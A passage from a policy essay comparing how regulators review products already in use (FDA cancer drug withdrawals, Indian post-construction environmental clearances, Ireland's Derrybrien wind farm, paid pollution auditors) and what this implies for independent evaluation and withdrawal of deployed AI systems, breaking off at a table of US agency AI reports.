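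In December 2022, Congress tried to shorten the wait by letting the FDA require that a confirmatory trial be under way before accelerated approval or within a set time afterwards. Drugs whose confirmatory trials had already begun at accelerated approval took a median of 2.8 years to convert to regular approval, compared with 5.6 years for the rest. The law may save less time than that comparison suggests, because companies with promising drugs may start their trials earlier. Tibau and colleagues included no drugs approved after 2022, so their figures do not measure the law's effect.

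### The FDA's 2021 review

In 2021 the FDA reviewed drug uses that had failed their trials but remained on the label. Ten of the 18 failures had become public since 2018. Manufacturers withdrew four of those ten uses at the FDA's request. In April the agency took the other six to a committee of outside cancer experts, whose advice it usually follows but does not have to.

| Drug and cancer | Votes to withdraw | Votes to keep | Position in July 2021 |
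|---|---|---|---|
| Pembrolizumab, stomach and gullet | 6 | 2 | Manufacturer withdrew it |
| Nivolumab, liver | 5 | 4 | Manufacturer withdrew it |
| Pembrolizumab, urinary tract | 3 | 5 | On the label |
| Atezolizumab, breast | 2 | 7 | On the label |
| Atezolizumab, urinary tract | 1 | 10 | On the label |
| Pembrolizumab, liver | 0 | 8 | On the label |

The review had an effect. Six of the 11 voluntary withdrawals since the programme began were in 2021. Gyawali and colleagues think the FDA may have become stricter, but they add that more failures were to be expected because it had also been granting more accelerated approvals, perhaps on weaker evidence.

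The committee voted to keep the four drugs on the label until another trial was complete, but it did not declare them effective. Waiting can be the right decision if the next trial will be informative and will finish soon. But patients keep taking a toxic drug in the meantime, and a company that could lose its approval has little reason to hurry. According to OncLive, the FDA later gave pembrolizumab regular approval for cancer of the urinary tract even though its confirmatory trial had failed.

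### Why a failed trial may not be enough

A drug that fails in a trial at one dose and in one group of patients may work under other conditions. Gefitinib failed in lung cancer patients generally, but the FDA later approved it for those whose tumours had mutations in the EGFR gene. Gemtuzumab, a leukaemia drug, returned at a lower dose, on a new schedule and for a different group of patients. In both cases the failed trial was a good reason to stop the original use, but not to abandon the drug.

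The FDA also sometimes lets a company run its confirmatory trial in patients other than those the accelerated approval covers, such as people at an earlier stage of the disease. This can extend a useful drug to more people, but if the trial fails, nobody knows whether the drug works for the original group.

Chance also affects trial results. Suppose that 100 drugs receive accelerated approval, and 60 of them lengthen life while 40 do not. If each trial has an 80 percent chance of detecting a real benefit, 12 of the 60 effective drugs will fail. If 5 percent of the useless drugs pass by luck, the other 38 will fail. Of the 50 drugs that fail, 12, or 24 percent, will be drugs that work. A regulator that withdrew all 50 would lose those 12, while one that kept all 50 would also keep 38 useless drugs and their side effects.

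On these numbers, a failed trial should usually lead to withdrawal unless other evidence supports the drug, as it did for nivolumab in melanoma. Withdrawal also has fairly minor consequences. All but two of the drugs that lost an indication stayed on the market for other uses, so doctors could still prescribe them for the withdrawn one, and many probably did. Gyawali and colleagues looked up 14 indications in a leading set of US treatment guidelines, and eight still carried a strong recommendation after the failed trial. Medicare, the US public insurer for older people, uses those guidelines in deciding what to pay for.

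Regulators have less excuse for leniency when withdrawing a product would cause little disruption, but withdrawal can still be difficult for them. When the FDA moved to withdraw approval of bevacizumab for breast cancer, the manufacturer objected and the public put pressure on the agency. Some patients and doctors believed the drug had helped, and some of them may have been right even though three trials had found no gain in survival. The agency could not hear opposing testimony from patients who had died while taking it.

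### Was the FDA biased?

Nobody has randomly told some reviewers that a failed drug is already on sale and others that it is awaiting approval. The nearest substitute is a comparison with Europe, which gives little sign that the FDA was unusually lenient. The European medicines regulator had never approved seven of the 18 indications, and two of those seven were still on US labels in July 2021. This could mean that a regulator with no earlier decision to defend is stricter, but some companies may never have applied in Europe. The European regulator approved the other four indications that the FDA had kept. It also kept two that had been removed in the United States, including bevacizumab for breast cancer.

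The 2021 review is more useful for checking whether people defend their own decisions. If they do, FDA staff should have wanted to keep the drugs and the outside experts should have wanted to remove them. The result was closer to the reverse, since the FDA had been asking companies to withdraw failed indications and the outside experts cast 36 of their 53 votes for keeping them. The experts may have had their own commitments, because cancer specialists may have prescribed these drugs. Still, the episode counts against the idea that the people who approved something are always the most reluctant to remove it.

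Tibau and colleagues studied only drugs with accelerated approval, so their study can't show whether these drugs later caused more harm than similar drugs that had passed a full trial before going on sale. *Predictors of withdrawal of anticancer drug indications granted accelerated approval*, a companion study by Tibau, Cliff and colleagues, found that the odds of withdrawal were more than four times as high for drugs whose early trials had suggested little benefit. This shows that the withdrawals were far from arbitrary, but it is less reassuring about the decisions to approve those drugs, because the early trial results were already available then.

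The drug record is therefore better evidence that the FDA was slow to act than that it refused to act. After the FDA pressed manufacturers, they withdrew six of the ten indications whose trials had recently failed. Before that, some indications had stayed on the label for years after their trials failed.

Developers often release AI systems based on proxies, as drug companies do with these drugs. A high score on a medical exam is a proxy for a chatbot giving patients good advice, much as a shrinking tumour is a proxy for a longer life, and either can mislead. In both fields, the company also produces much of the later evidence. But a drug company with an accelerated approval must by law run a trial with a stated goal, and most AI developers have no such duty. If the FDA takes more than a year to act on a clear failure, reviewers of AI may take longer to act on less clear evidence.

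Unlike a drug company, an AI developer can change its product within days. That makes some leniency toward AI more reasonable, but it also makes old evidence less useful. A company could answer every bad result by saying that reviewers had tested an earlier version.

### India's buildings without permission

Withdrawing approval to use a drug for a particular cancer doesn't destroy the drug, but when a developer has already built something without permission, refusing permission may mean tearing it down. Indian courts have struggled for years with acts completed before anyone has ruled on them, which lawyers call faits accomplis.

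Since 2006, Indian rules have required developers of large projects to obtain environmental clearance before construction begins. In 2017 the environment ministry issued a notification giving developers who had started without clearance six months to apply for it. Applicants had to pay for an assessment of the damage and for repairs. In 2021 the ministry issued an office memorandum that offered a similar route with no deadline. Mongabay India, an environmental news site, cites a report that the ministry had cleared more than 100 projects after the fact and begun processing at least 150 more, including coal and iron mines.

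On 16 May 2025, two Supreme Court judges, A.S. Oka and Ujjal Bhuyan, struck down both measures in *Vanashakti v. Union of India* and barred the government from creating similar ones. Projects that already had clearance could keep it, but those without it faced demolition.

The Confederation of Real Estate Developers' Associations of India asked the court to reconsider. Oka had left the court by then, so Bhuyan sat with Chief Justice B.R. Gavai and K. Vinod Chandran. On 18 November 2025 the court recalled the May judgment by two votes to one, with Bhuyan dissenting. The recall put both measures back in force until the court could hear the case again.

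### The majority's use of reversal costs

Gavai's opinion was based largely on the cost of demolition. He counted public projects worth about ₹20,000 crore (200 billion rupees) that were finished or nearly finished. They included a 962-bed hospital in Odisha, an airport in Karnataka and several plants for treating polluted water. Verdictum's *Demolition Of Completed Projects Results In Throwing Valuable Public Resources In Dustbin* quotes him asking whether it could be in the public interest for so much public money "to go in the dustbin".

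Taken literally, that is a sunk cost argument, since the money was gone whatever the court decided. But Gavai also had a better argument, based on future costs. The law allowed projects of these kinds, so their owners could apply for clearance after demolition and build them again. The public would then pay for the demolition and the rebuilding, and both would cause pollution. If the government would rebuild the same hospital, the original price is a rough guide to what it would have to spend.

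This argument is weakest in assuming that the projects would get clearance. Mongabay India notes that developers cannot count on clearance even for permitted kinds of projects. An assessment might have found that the airport should be somewhere else, in which case nobody would rebuild it on the same site and the cost of doing so would be irrelevant. So the size of the reversal cost depended partly on whether the airport should be on that site, which the missing assessment should have settled.

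The majority also compared approval mainly with demolition, although courts had used a milder remedy before. In *Common Cause* (2017), the Supreme Court suspended mines that had operated without clearance, charged their owners the full value of the minerals extracted illegally, and let the mines restart only after they obtained clearance. Suspending a hospital with patients in it would have done harm, but much less than demolishing it. For a building that had not yet opened, suspension would mainly have caused delay.

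Gavai also argued from fairness. In January 2024 the court had temporarily frozen the 2021 scheme while it considered the case. According to SCC Online, a legal news service, he objected that projects cleared before the freeze would survive while similar ones that had been close to clearance would face demolition. The court's own order did create this unfairness, but the court could have corrected it by protecting the projects caught in the freeze, without reopening the scheme to everyone else.

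### Why the dissent thought this rewarded violation

Bhuyan rejected the argument about pollution from demolition, though he said it seemed attractive at first. The environment ministry had not asked for a review of the May judgment. The request came from developers who he thought had shown little respect for the law. He also rejected Gavai's claim that fines were enough of a deterrent, because a fine pays for damage after it happens, while prior clearance is required in order to prevent it.

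To illustrate Bhuyan's concern about incentives, suppose a developer expects a profit of 100 million rupees from a factory. Officials would refuse permission one time in five, and waiting for their answer would cost 10 million. The developer would make an average of 70 million by applying first, but 100 million by building without permission if officials always approve finished factories. A fine would have to exceed 30 million to make the developer wait, or 60 million if officials caught only half of those who built illegally.

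Each decision to spare an illegal factory could be right even if the practice led to more illegal factories, just as it could when firms entrench a system before its review. The largest projects would benefit most because they cost the most to undo. Law and Other Things' *Nature vs. Necessity* warns of a system that closes small violators and lets large ones pay to stay open. Such a system also gives developers a reason to build quickly, before anyone can stop them.

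According to Supreme Court Observer's *Vanashakti III restores rule and exception*, Bhuyan thought the court could deal with individual hardship by clarifying or modifying one paragraph of the May judgment, so he was not insisting that the hospital be demolished. He and the majority therefore disagreed mainly about whether a few expensive cases justified bringing back the general scheme. The majority's examples were all public projects, but the scheme also covered private mines and housing.

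### The final judgment

Three other judges heard the case afresh and ruled on 29 July 2026. They held that prior clearance is mandatory and that a project built without it should ordinarily face closure, and demolition where necessary. They upheld the 2017 notification because it had a deadline and covered only existing violations, but struck down the 2021 memorandum because it set up a permanent scheme, which the government could not do by administrative instruction. Roy reports in *Centre can't grant retrospective Environmental Clearance through OM route* that the government may still offer a narrow amnesty in exceptional cases, but only by formally amending the rules.

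The judges also explained why a review after construction is a poor substitute for one before it. SCC Online's *Can an Office Memorandum Create a Perpetual Ex Post Facto Environmental Clearance* (2026) summarises their view that once the project exists, officials can no longer properly consider alternatives or consult the public. The site has also changed by then, so nobody can measure its original condition.

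Even so, the ruling spared almost everything already built or under way. Clearances granted under either measure remain valid unless someone challenges them individually. Officials must finish processing pending applications and may reconsider some they rejected because of the earlier rulings. Supreme Court Observer's *Vanashakti III* reports that the court explained this by again citing the ₹20,000 crore of public projects and the harm that demolition would do.

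The environmental lawyer Ritwick Dutta, in *A weak legal foundation*, thinks the judgment is unlikely to deter future violators. The Leaflet's *Vanashakti III Doesn't Close the Door on Ex-Post Facto Environmental Clearance* argues that the court stated a strict rule and then justified departing from it, which showed the government how to design its next amnesty. But the judgment also closed the scheme to new applicants, which removes the easiest route to clearance after the fact. A developer who starts building illegally today has to hope that the government will pass an amnesty or that the court will make an exception.

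The outcome follows a pattern in the court's earlier cases. In *Alembic Pharmaceuticals* (2020), it struck down another scheme for late clearance but let the factories stay open and charged each unit ₹10 crore (100 million rupees). In a later case it declared clearance non-negotiable but let a steel plant keep running while its application was pending, partly because of the jobs at stake. The judges were consistently stricter in stating the rule than in applying it to the plants under review, though these are prominent cases rather than a random sample.

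### Derrybrien, where the answer was no

Regulators do sometimes refuse permission after construction, as they did for Derrybrien, a wind farm of 70 turbines on a mountainside in County Galway, Ireland. During construction in October 2003, a landslide displaced about half a million cubic metres of peat. It also killed about 50,000 fish, according to The Irish Times' *ESB to decommission Derrybrien wind farm’s 70 turbines*. The owner, a subsidiary of the electricity company ESB, finished the project, which had been producing power since 2006.

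Ireland had never carried out a proper environmental assessment of the Derrybrien wind farm. Agriland, an Irish farming news site, reports that the EU's Court of Justice fined the country €5 million in November 2019, plus €15,000 for each further day. The following year, ESB's subsidiary applied for substitute consent, a form of retrospective permission, which the national planning board refused on 4 February 2022. Galway Bay FM's *An Bord Pleanala refuses substitute consent for Derrybrien windfarm* reports that the board found repairs since 2003 had not fully dealt with the effects of the landslide. ESB stopped the turbines and announced in March that it would decommission them (ESB, 2022).

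Several things made refusal easier than in India. The wind farm was about 1 percent of the wind capacity on the island of Ireland, so the grid could manage without it. It had been running for about 16 years, and turbines often last 20 to 25 years, so much of its useful life was over. The damage was also visible and well documented. Politicians could not rescue the project either. A minister told the Oireachtas (2022), Ireland's parliament, that the law barred him from intervening in individual planning cases.

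A project without proper permission normally gains from every month of delay, but the daily fine made delay expensive. By the time of the refusal, the dispute had cost Irish taxpayers more than €17 million. Approval after a proper assessment would probably have ended the fines too, so they were a reason to reach a decision but not necessarily to refuse. A fine like this would be one way to stop reviewers of AI from leaving a dangerous system in use by never reaching a decision.

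Even this refusal did not undo everything. Coimisiún Pleanála's *Case reference*, a record from the planning board's successor, describes a later application to leave the parts of the wind farm at and below ground level in place. Digging foundations out of unstable peat could do more harm than leaving them, so partial removal may be the best option, though it means the site will not return to its original state.

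### Were the late permissions biased?

To compare decisions before and after construction, a researcher would need to know how often officials refused built projects and how often they refused planned projects with similar risks. A count of more than 100 late clearances does not include refusals, so officials may have cleared sound projects and refused bad ones, or cleared nearly everything. The two groups would also differ because developers who expect refusal have more reason to build first. Officials also could not assess a finished project in the same way as a planned one, because construction destroys some of the evidence.

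The changes of judge in the Vanashakti case come closer to a test of whether people defend their own decisions. Bhuyan was the only judge to sit on both the May and November benches, and he stood by his earlier ruling, while the two newcomers reversed it. This fits escalation of commitment, but Bhuyan was defending a refusal, so attachment to a past decision can make a reviewer harsher as well as more lenient. He may also simply have been right. The final bench, which included no judge from the earlier two, agreed with him that prior clearance was mandatory but shared the November majority's reluctance to demolish. Three benches are too few to separate the judges' attachment to their own rulings from their legal opinions.

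Nobody seems to have compared pollution from projects that received late clearance with pollution from projects that applied on time. The worst harm at Derrybrien came before the refusal, so the case cannot show what harm a more lenient board would have allowed. The Indian judges gave reversal costs as a reason, which is strong evidence that those costs influenced them, but the record cannot show that they gave the costs too much weight.

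Many AI systems reach the public as these projects did, without a regulator's permission, and users may depend on them by the time a review starts. The Indian arguments about lost services and unequal treatment would apply to these systems too. A reviewer could face the same choice between accepting one system and discouraging the next developer from releasing a system before seeking approval.

The argument about demolition applies much less well to AI, because switching off a model does not destroy it. Anthropic could restore Fable 5 without rebuilding it. A reviewer can therefore often suspend an AI system, examine it and bring it back if it proves safe, as Indian courts could do with a mine but not with a half-demolished hospital.

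Late assessment of an AI model can also be more thorough than that of a building site, because testers can still run the same model under controlled conditions. They may find it harder to assess the model's effects on the organisations around it. For example, a hospital that dismissed its triage nurses when it bought an AI tool can no longer compare the tool's decisions with theirs.

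## Whether the reviewer's employer and paymaster change the verdict

Working for the body that approved a product does not always make a reviewer lenient. In 2021 the FDA's own staff were stricter about failed cancer drugs than the outside experts who advised them. But a reviewer's position can still influence the verdict, because reviewers may want to defend an earlier decision, please whoever pays them, or keep their access to the system, which an annoyed developer could take away. These incentives need different remedies. Giving the decision to a colleague who wasn't involved in the earlier one doesn't remove the influence of a developer's fee, and an evaluator who takes no money from developers can still lose access.

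### One office for approval and withdrawal

*Drug Safety* (2006), a report by the US Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, describes how the FDA handled drug risks in the early 2000s. The Office of New Drugs approved drugs and also decided on warnings, restrictions and withdrawal if a drug later seemed dangerous. The Office of Drug Safety studied reports of side effects but could only give advice. It had 106 staff in 2005, compared with 715 in the Office of New Drugs.

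The approving office sometimes replied late to this advice or not at all, and several safety staff described their advice as falling into a "black hole". The safety office kept no record of which recommendations the approving office had followed, so nobody could say how often that office had rejected its advice or whether it had been right to do so. The FDA also had no agreed criteria for when a risk justified a stronger warning or a withdrawal.

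One of the four drugs GAO studied was Bextra, an arthritis painkiller that the FDA approved in November 2001. Some patients who took it developed severe skin reactions, and at least four died. In 2002 the two offices agreed to add this risk to the label. In March 2004 the safety staff found that doctors and patients were reporting such reactions 13 times as often for Bextra as for Vioxx, a similar drug. They recommended a boxed warning, the most serious kind on a US drug label, but the approving office did not agree.

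The approving office instead asked for more comparisons, including one with an antibiotic that also contained sulfa, a substance that can cause allergic reactions. The safety staff thought this a poor comparison, because the antibiotic treated infections that could kill, while Bextra mostly relieved chronic pain. Even so, Bextra looked worse than the antibiotic. The safety staff then compared it with three other arthritis drugs, one of which had no reported cases. In August, five months after the original recommendation, the approving office accepted the need for a boxed warning, which the FDA announced in December.

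By then the FDA was also worried about heart problems in patients taking this type of painkiller. In February 2005, two committees of outside advisers voted 17 to 13, with two abstentions, that Bextra should stay on the market. In April the FDA asked the manufacturer to withdraw the drug anyway, and it did. The agency reasoned that Bextra carried the same heart risk as similar drugs and a higher risk of skin reactions, with no special benefit.

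The approving office seems to have been defending its own decision during the five-month delay. Each new comparison gave Bextra another chance to look acceptable, while patients kept taking it without the stronger warning. But reports of side effects are weak evidence because they can't establish how common a reaction is, so a careful reviewer with nothing to defend might also have wanted another comparison. The two offices' staff also had different training. The approving office's doctors relied mainly on clinical trials and the safety office's staff on data from the wider population, so they would probably have disagreed about some drugs even if neither office had approved them.

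In GAO's other cases, one office was not always stricter than the other. Deaths among people taking Baycol, a cholesterol drug, alarmed both offices in April 2001, and the manufacturer withdrew it that August. In 1997, the FDA chose a new label for Propulsid, a heartburn drug linked to dangerous heart rhythms, though some staff in both offices wanted stronger action. The drug stayed on general sale until 2000, although a study found that a 1998 warning had not significantly reduced prescriptions to patients who should not have taken it. GAO picked drugs with known safety problems and did not judge the science, so its cases show how the process could cause delay but not how often it did.

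### What the FDA changed

In 2005 the FDA created a Drug Safety Oversight Board, whose members may not vote on a drug if they worked on its approval or its later safety review. This rule excludes both people who might defend the drug and people who might defend their own warning about it. However, the board included managers who oversaw drug approvals, and it could only advise the head of the FDA's drug centre, who was in charge of both the approval and safety offices.

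Congress strengthened the FDA in 2007 by letting it require safety studies of drugs already on sale and fine companies that failed to do them. The next year, the two offices signed an agreement to contribute equally to safety decisions. According to GAO's *Drug Safety* (2009), the approving office still made the final decision in most cases, because the FDA thought that office's staff had the broadest expertise in weighing risks against benefits. By then, the safety office had gained only the power to accept or reject the brand names of new drugs.

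GAO also interviewed a non-representative sample of 52 employees, of whom 39 thought the safety office had gained influence since 2006. In the approving office, 14 of 22 said the safety office was now an equal partner, but 17 of 30 in the safety office said the approving office's view still carried more weight. The safety office grew from 114 to 193 staff over roughly the same period, so it might have gained influence even without the agreement.

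Some critics wanted drug safety work completely separated from drug approval. The Institute of Medicine's *The Future of Drug Safety* (2007) lists several proposals for an independent drug safety centre. Such a centre would have had no approvals of its own to defend, but it would also have known less than the approving office about each drug and the patients who needed it.

### Giving the decision to someone else

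Barry Staw's 1976 experiment began the research on escalation. In later advice for managers, he and Jerry Ross recommended replacing managers partway through a project, or having different people make the first and later decisions. Dunegan, Barton and Duchon (1989), in *An Empirical Test of Staw and Ross Prescriptions*, tested this idea on 123 employees with managerial experience at an international engineering firm.

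The employees read that their division had set aside $100,000 to win a sale. It had spent $60,000, and the customer now seemed likely to buy from a competitor. They could stop and lose the $60,000, or spend the remaining $40,000 for a 20 percent chance of recovering the full $100,000. Continuing would lose $80,000 on average, so stopping was the better choice.

Half the employees read that they had authorised the spending themselves, and the other half read that a predecessor had. Within each group, some read that the person responsible had shown good judgement, and others poor judgement. The table shows how many chose to continue.

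| Who had authorised the spending | After praise for the decision | After criticism of the decision |
|---|---|---|
| The participant | 21 of 31 (68%) | 9 of 29 (31%) |
| A predecessor | 11 of 28 (39%) | 15 of 30 (50%) |

Responsibility alone made little difference. Of those who had supposedly made the first decision, 50 percent continued, compared with 45 percent of newcomers. But the people responsible reacted strongly to feedback, and were the most likely of all to continue after praise and the least likely after criticism. Feedback had no clear effect on the newcomers. Dunegan and colleagues therefore advise companies to keep the original decision-makers and to describe disappointing results harshly.

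That advice goes further than the evidence. Stopping was always the better choice in this scenario, so the experiment can't show whether criticism improved people's judgement or just made them more willing to stop. A hospital manager criticised for approving a triage tool might withdraw a sound tool as readily as a dangerous one. The praised and criticised groups also read differently worded options, one about saving $40,000 and the other about accepting a loss of $60,000, which may explain some of the difference.

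Evidence from real banks gives more support for changing the decision-maker. At the California banks that Staw and colleagues studied, turnover among senior executives predicted the recognition of bad loans, but not the reverse. Something else could still have caused both, such as a new owner who wanted different managers and cleaner accounts.

Even if new executives did cause the banks to recognise more bad loans, they may not have judged the loans more accurately. The new chiefs at Indian government-owned banks seem to have set aside extra money mostly to protect themselves. So there is better evidence that a new decision-maker reaches a different verdict than that the new verdict is right.

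### When the company pays

Drug companies have paid fees to the FDA since 1992. By 2005 these fees supplied about half the budget of the office that approves new drugs and just over a quarter of the safety office's budget. In return, the FDA promised to meet deadlines, such as finishing 90 percent of its priority reviews of new drugs within six months. The Institute of Medicine concluded that the fees had severely skewed the focus of the FDA's drug centre toward reviewing and approving new drugs.

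The deadlines committed the FDA to deciding quickly, not to approving drugs. But staff who have a deadline for new drugs and none for old ones will tend to put off reviewing the old ones, which stay on sale in the meantime. So companies can benefit from paying for a regulator's work even if the money never influences a verdict.

It is unclear whether the fees made drugs less safe. The withdrawal rate rose from 1.56 percent in 1993–1996 to 5.34 percent in 1997–2000, but it had been 4.39 percent in 1985–1988, before the fees began. The 15 withdrawals from 1985 to 2000 are too few to reveal a trend.

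Better evidence on whether it matters who pays the reviewer comes from factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. Since 1996, highly polluting plants there have had to hire private auditors to measure their emissions three times a year and report to the state regulator. Each plant chose and paid its own auditor. Plants typically paid less than it cost to take the measurements properly, which suggests that auditors were inventing some of them.

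Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the regulator to test a different system. They took all 473 plants in two industrial regions that had to hire such auditors, and randomly assigned half of them to new rules for two years. The researchers randomly chose an auditor for each of these plants, and a central fund paid the auditor a flat fee that covered the measurements and a modest profit. Independent engineers returned unannounced to repeat a random 20 percent of the readings. In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings matched the engineers'.

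Under the old rules, 29 percent of readings falsely showed a plant meeting the pollution standard. Many of these readings were just below the limit, where they would presumably draw less suspicion than very low readings. The new rules cut false reports of compliance by 23 percentage points, or about 80 percent. Auditors who worked under both sets of rules at once reported more honestly under the new ones, so the improvement did not depend on finding more honest people.

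The plants also cut their average emissions by 0.21 standard deviations, mostly because the dirtiest plants cleaned up. The regulator reserved its harshest penalties for plants far above the limit, so those plants had the most to fear from honest reports. More accurate audits would probably have reduced pollution less if the regulator had been unable or unwilling to punish anyone.

Duflo and colleagues introduced all the rules together, so the experiment can't separate the effect of central payment from the effects of random assignment or re-checks. They have some non-experimental evidence that paying for accuracy helped in the second year. Under the old rules, auditors could already lose their licences for false reports and could not audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, but they had little reason to expect anyone to check their readings.

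Credit ratings are a closer match for AI reviews because they are forecasts rather than measurements. Duflo and colleagues cite research on two agencies that rated the same companies, one paid by the companies and the other by investors. The ratings differed more when the company-paid agency seemed to have more business at stake. Duflo and colleagues also cite a study of a single agency, in which the team that monitored existing ratings judged complex debt more accurately than the team that issued them. The second study gives some support to the FDA's critics, who wanted approval and later monitoring kept apart, though neither study was a randomized experiment.

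### Who pays and admits AI evaluators

A Gujarat plant that submitted no audit could lose its water and electricity. Most AI developers face no such penalty for refusing an outside evaluation, so an evaluator usually needs the developer's permission to see anything beyond the public product. METR and Apollo Research, two of the best-known evaluators, both face this problem but have made different choices about money.

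METR, a nonprofit that studies what AI agents can do and whether people could lose control of them, takes no money from AI companies. Donors provide most of its income, and it also gets funding from Britain's AI Security Institute and does some paid work for the EU's AI Office. It refuses donations from employees of the leading developers, but it accepts a significant amount of free use of AI companies' models, which it needs for its research.

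Apollo Research generally charges clients a fair market price but refuses any fee that depends on what it finds, according to its *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025). It accepts no other grants or investments from organisations it evaluates, and it removes staff from an evaluation if they have a financial interest in the organisation being evaluated. These rules prevent a client from buying a particular result, but a disappointed client can still hire someone else next time, as plants in Gujarat could under the old rules.

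METR avoids that problem by refusing fees, but it still needs the companies' cooperation. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes the terms on which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let it examine AI agents at work inside the companies. The companies gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' unedited written reasoning, and told it how they used and monitored the models.

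The companies had no right to approve the published report. METR calls this a meaningful improvement, because earlier agreements had required it to submit some reports for approval. But the companies could remove or anonymise their own non-public information. A company could also leave the project at any point before it approved the use of that information, and METR would not tell the public. Readers know that four companies stayed, but they can't tell whether any others joined and then left. If companies with bad results are more likely to leave, the report will make the industry look safer than it is.

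METR acknowledges that its need for good relationships with companies affected both these terms and its own judgement. It was slow to object to redactions and tried not to invite comparisons between companies. It sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither well supported nor important to the conclusion. METR stands by its findings, and leaving out weak claims may be good practice. The omissions would matter more if METR had held flattering claims to a lower standard of proof, but outsiders cannot check whether it did.

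Secrecy makes such checks harder. METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) explains that only the researchers directly involved may know the most sensitive facts about an unreleased model, including which company is developing it. Developers have good reasons to want this secrecy, but it leaves fewer colleagues able to notice if someone on the project has become too accommodating.

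METR depends on developers for access, but it has still criticised one in public. In a review of part of an Anthropic risk report, METR (2026) said the evidence did not adequately support the company's conclusion that the risk was very low, though METR agreed with that conclusion. The review therefore doesn't show what would happen if an evaluator told the public that a profitable model should be withdrawn from the market.

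The developer and some governments can order a model's withdrawal, but METR and Apollo cannot. The European Commission has that power under the EU's AI Act, and the US Commerce Department in effect used export controls to withdraw Fable 5. The department's own testers, CAISI, examined the model's safeguards, but the public learned their opinion from Anthropic and from officials speaking to reporters.

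In most cases, therefore, the developer still makes the decision. Like the FDA's approving office, it chose to release the system and decides whether to act on outside advice. Unlike the FDA, it also earns money for as long as the system stays in use.

### Whether outsiders exaggerate the danger

Developers could reply that outsiders understand a system less well and have their own reasons to find it dangerous. FDA managers made a similar complaint about their safety staff in a dispute over the arthritis drug Arava. In 2002 the safety staff linked Arava to liver failure and recommended withdrawing it. The approving office set up a panel of senior managers, including some from the safety office, and most of the panel thought the drug was a likely cause in only 2 of 16 cases. Outside liver specialists found no definite cases, though they considered some possible.

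In March 2003 a committee of outside advisers voted unanimously that the benefits of the drug Arava outweighed its risks. The heads of the drug centre then criticised the safety staff for a "bias toward concluding that the risk is as large as possible". They may have been right, because people whose job is to find harm get little credit when a useful drug stays on sale.

However, the approving office had hired the specialists and had not allowed the safety staff to present their analysis to the committee. A safety reviewer who had not worked on the original analysis looked at 13 foreign cases and also found a possible link. Preventing reviewers from presenting their findings is a poor way to deal with exaggeration, because some of them are right. In 2004 the approving office stopped an epidemiologist from presenting evidence that antidepressants were linked to suicidal thoughts in children.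 Two senior FDA officials later told GAO this had been a mistake.

AI evaluators could have a similar bias. METR's stated mission includes warning the world about loss of control over AI, and its donors may be more willing to give if that danger looks serious. Refusing company money removes one conflict of interest but could leave another that biases reviews against approval. This does not seem to have swayed METR in the Anthropic case, since it accepted that the risk was very low.

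That review also shows that outsiders can be stricter because they lack information. METR said it would probably have rejected the conclusion if it had relied only on the evidence in Anthropic's original report. It changed its assessment because of later evidence, including its own tests of the model. If a developer withholds information and then complains that outside reviewers exaggerate, it is partly responsible for the exaggeration.

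### Adapting the Gujarat rules to AI

The Gujarat rules are the only safeguard against these incentives that has succeeded in a randomized field experiment, and that experiment was about pollution. Experiments on spending give mixed support for having someone else make the later decision, and bank records give some support. The case for guaranteeing evaluators access to AI systems rests on analogy, since nobody seems to have tested whether evaluators who can't lose their access reach different verdicts.

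A version of the Gujarat rules for AI might have developers pay into a common fund, which a public body would use to pay the evaluators it assigned. The law would have to guarantee evaluators access, or a developer could reject an assigned evaluator by denying it access. A second team would repeat some of the tests without warning, and evaluators would earn more for accurate results, whether those were reassuring or alarming. Unlike a simple ban on company money, this would discourage exaggeration as well as leniency.

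Random assignment would be hard if only a few organisations had the skills to evaluate the most capable models. Re-checks would work better for some findings than others. A second team could repeat an attempt to get past a model's safeguards if the developer kept the same version available, but it could not re-measure a judgement that a catastrophe is very unlikely the way engineers in Gujarat re-measured chimney smoke.

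## What reviews of deployed AI systems have decided

The largest group of decisions about AI already in use comes from the US government. In April 2025 it gave federal agencies a year to make their riskiest systems meet minimum safety practices or stop using them. Each agency judged its own systems, so the organisation that had chosen a system usually also decided whether to keep it. Developers have published fewer decisions, but one developer withdrew a product within days.

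### The April 2026 deadline

The rule comes from *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025), a memo (M-25-21) from the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that oversees federal agencies. The safety practices apply to high-impact AI, meaning AI whose output is a principal basis for decisions or actions that significantly affect people's rights or safety. Intelligence agencies are exempt.

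Agencies must test a high-impact system before deploying it, assess its likely effects, monitor it, train the staff who operate it and make sure people can intervene. Where appropriate, they must also let those affected appeal to a human and let users and the public comment. Someone in the agency who did not help develop the system must review the assessment, and an official must sign to accept the risk. OMB encourages agencies to choose an official who is accountable for the system's results, so the official who accepts the risk may also have the most to lose if the system is withdrawn.

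If a high-impact use still did not follow the required practices on 3 April 2026, the agency had to "safely discontinue" it. Small, short pilots were exempt if the agency's chief AI officer certified them. That officer could also waive a practice for a particular system if following the practice would increase the overall risk or create "an unacceptable impediment to critical agency operations". The second ground lets an agency keep a system because removing it would be too disruptive. The agency must put its reasons for a waiver in writing, tell OMB within 30 days, publish a summary and renew the waiver every year.

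The deadline mostly tested whether agencies had followed these steps rather than whether their systems were safe. OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025) lists the questions agencies must answer in their inventories, the public lists of their AI uses. Most of the safety questions are multiple choice. An agency must state whether it tested a system but not how well the system performed, so a tool with poor results could still have a complete entry. M-25-21 requires agencies to stop using AI whose risks they cannot properly reduce, but no inventory question covers that decision.

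### The deadline before it

Agencies had already faced a similar deadline under the Biden administration's version of the memo, OMB's *Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), which set minimum practices for AI that affected people's rights or safety. Just Security reports that agencies had to follow these practices from December 2024 and stop using any system they could not make compliant. They could apply for an extension for a particular use.

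The Trump administration replaced that memo in April 2025, keeping most of the practices but giving agencies another 365 days. A system that had missed the December 2024 deadline gained about 16 months, and its agency did not have to explain why it needed them. The new administration presumably wanted its own rules and was not trying to help particular systems, but the result was an extension for all such systems, which could benefit from the delay regardless of their merits.

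### What the agencies reported

FedScoop, a news site that covers government technology, asked 28 agencies what they had done. The table is based on its article *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready*, which also compares several of the answers with the agencies' inventories.

| Agency | What it told FedScoop | What its inventory showed |
|---|---|---|
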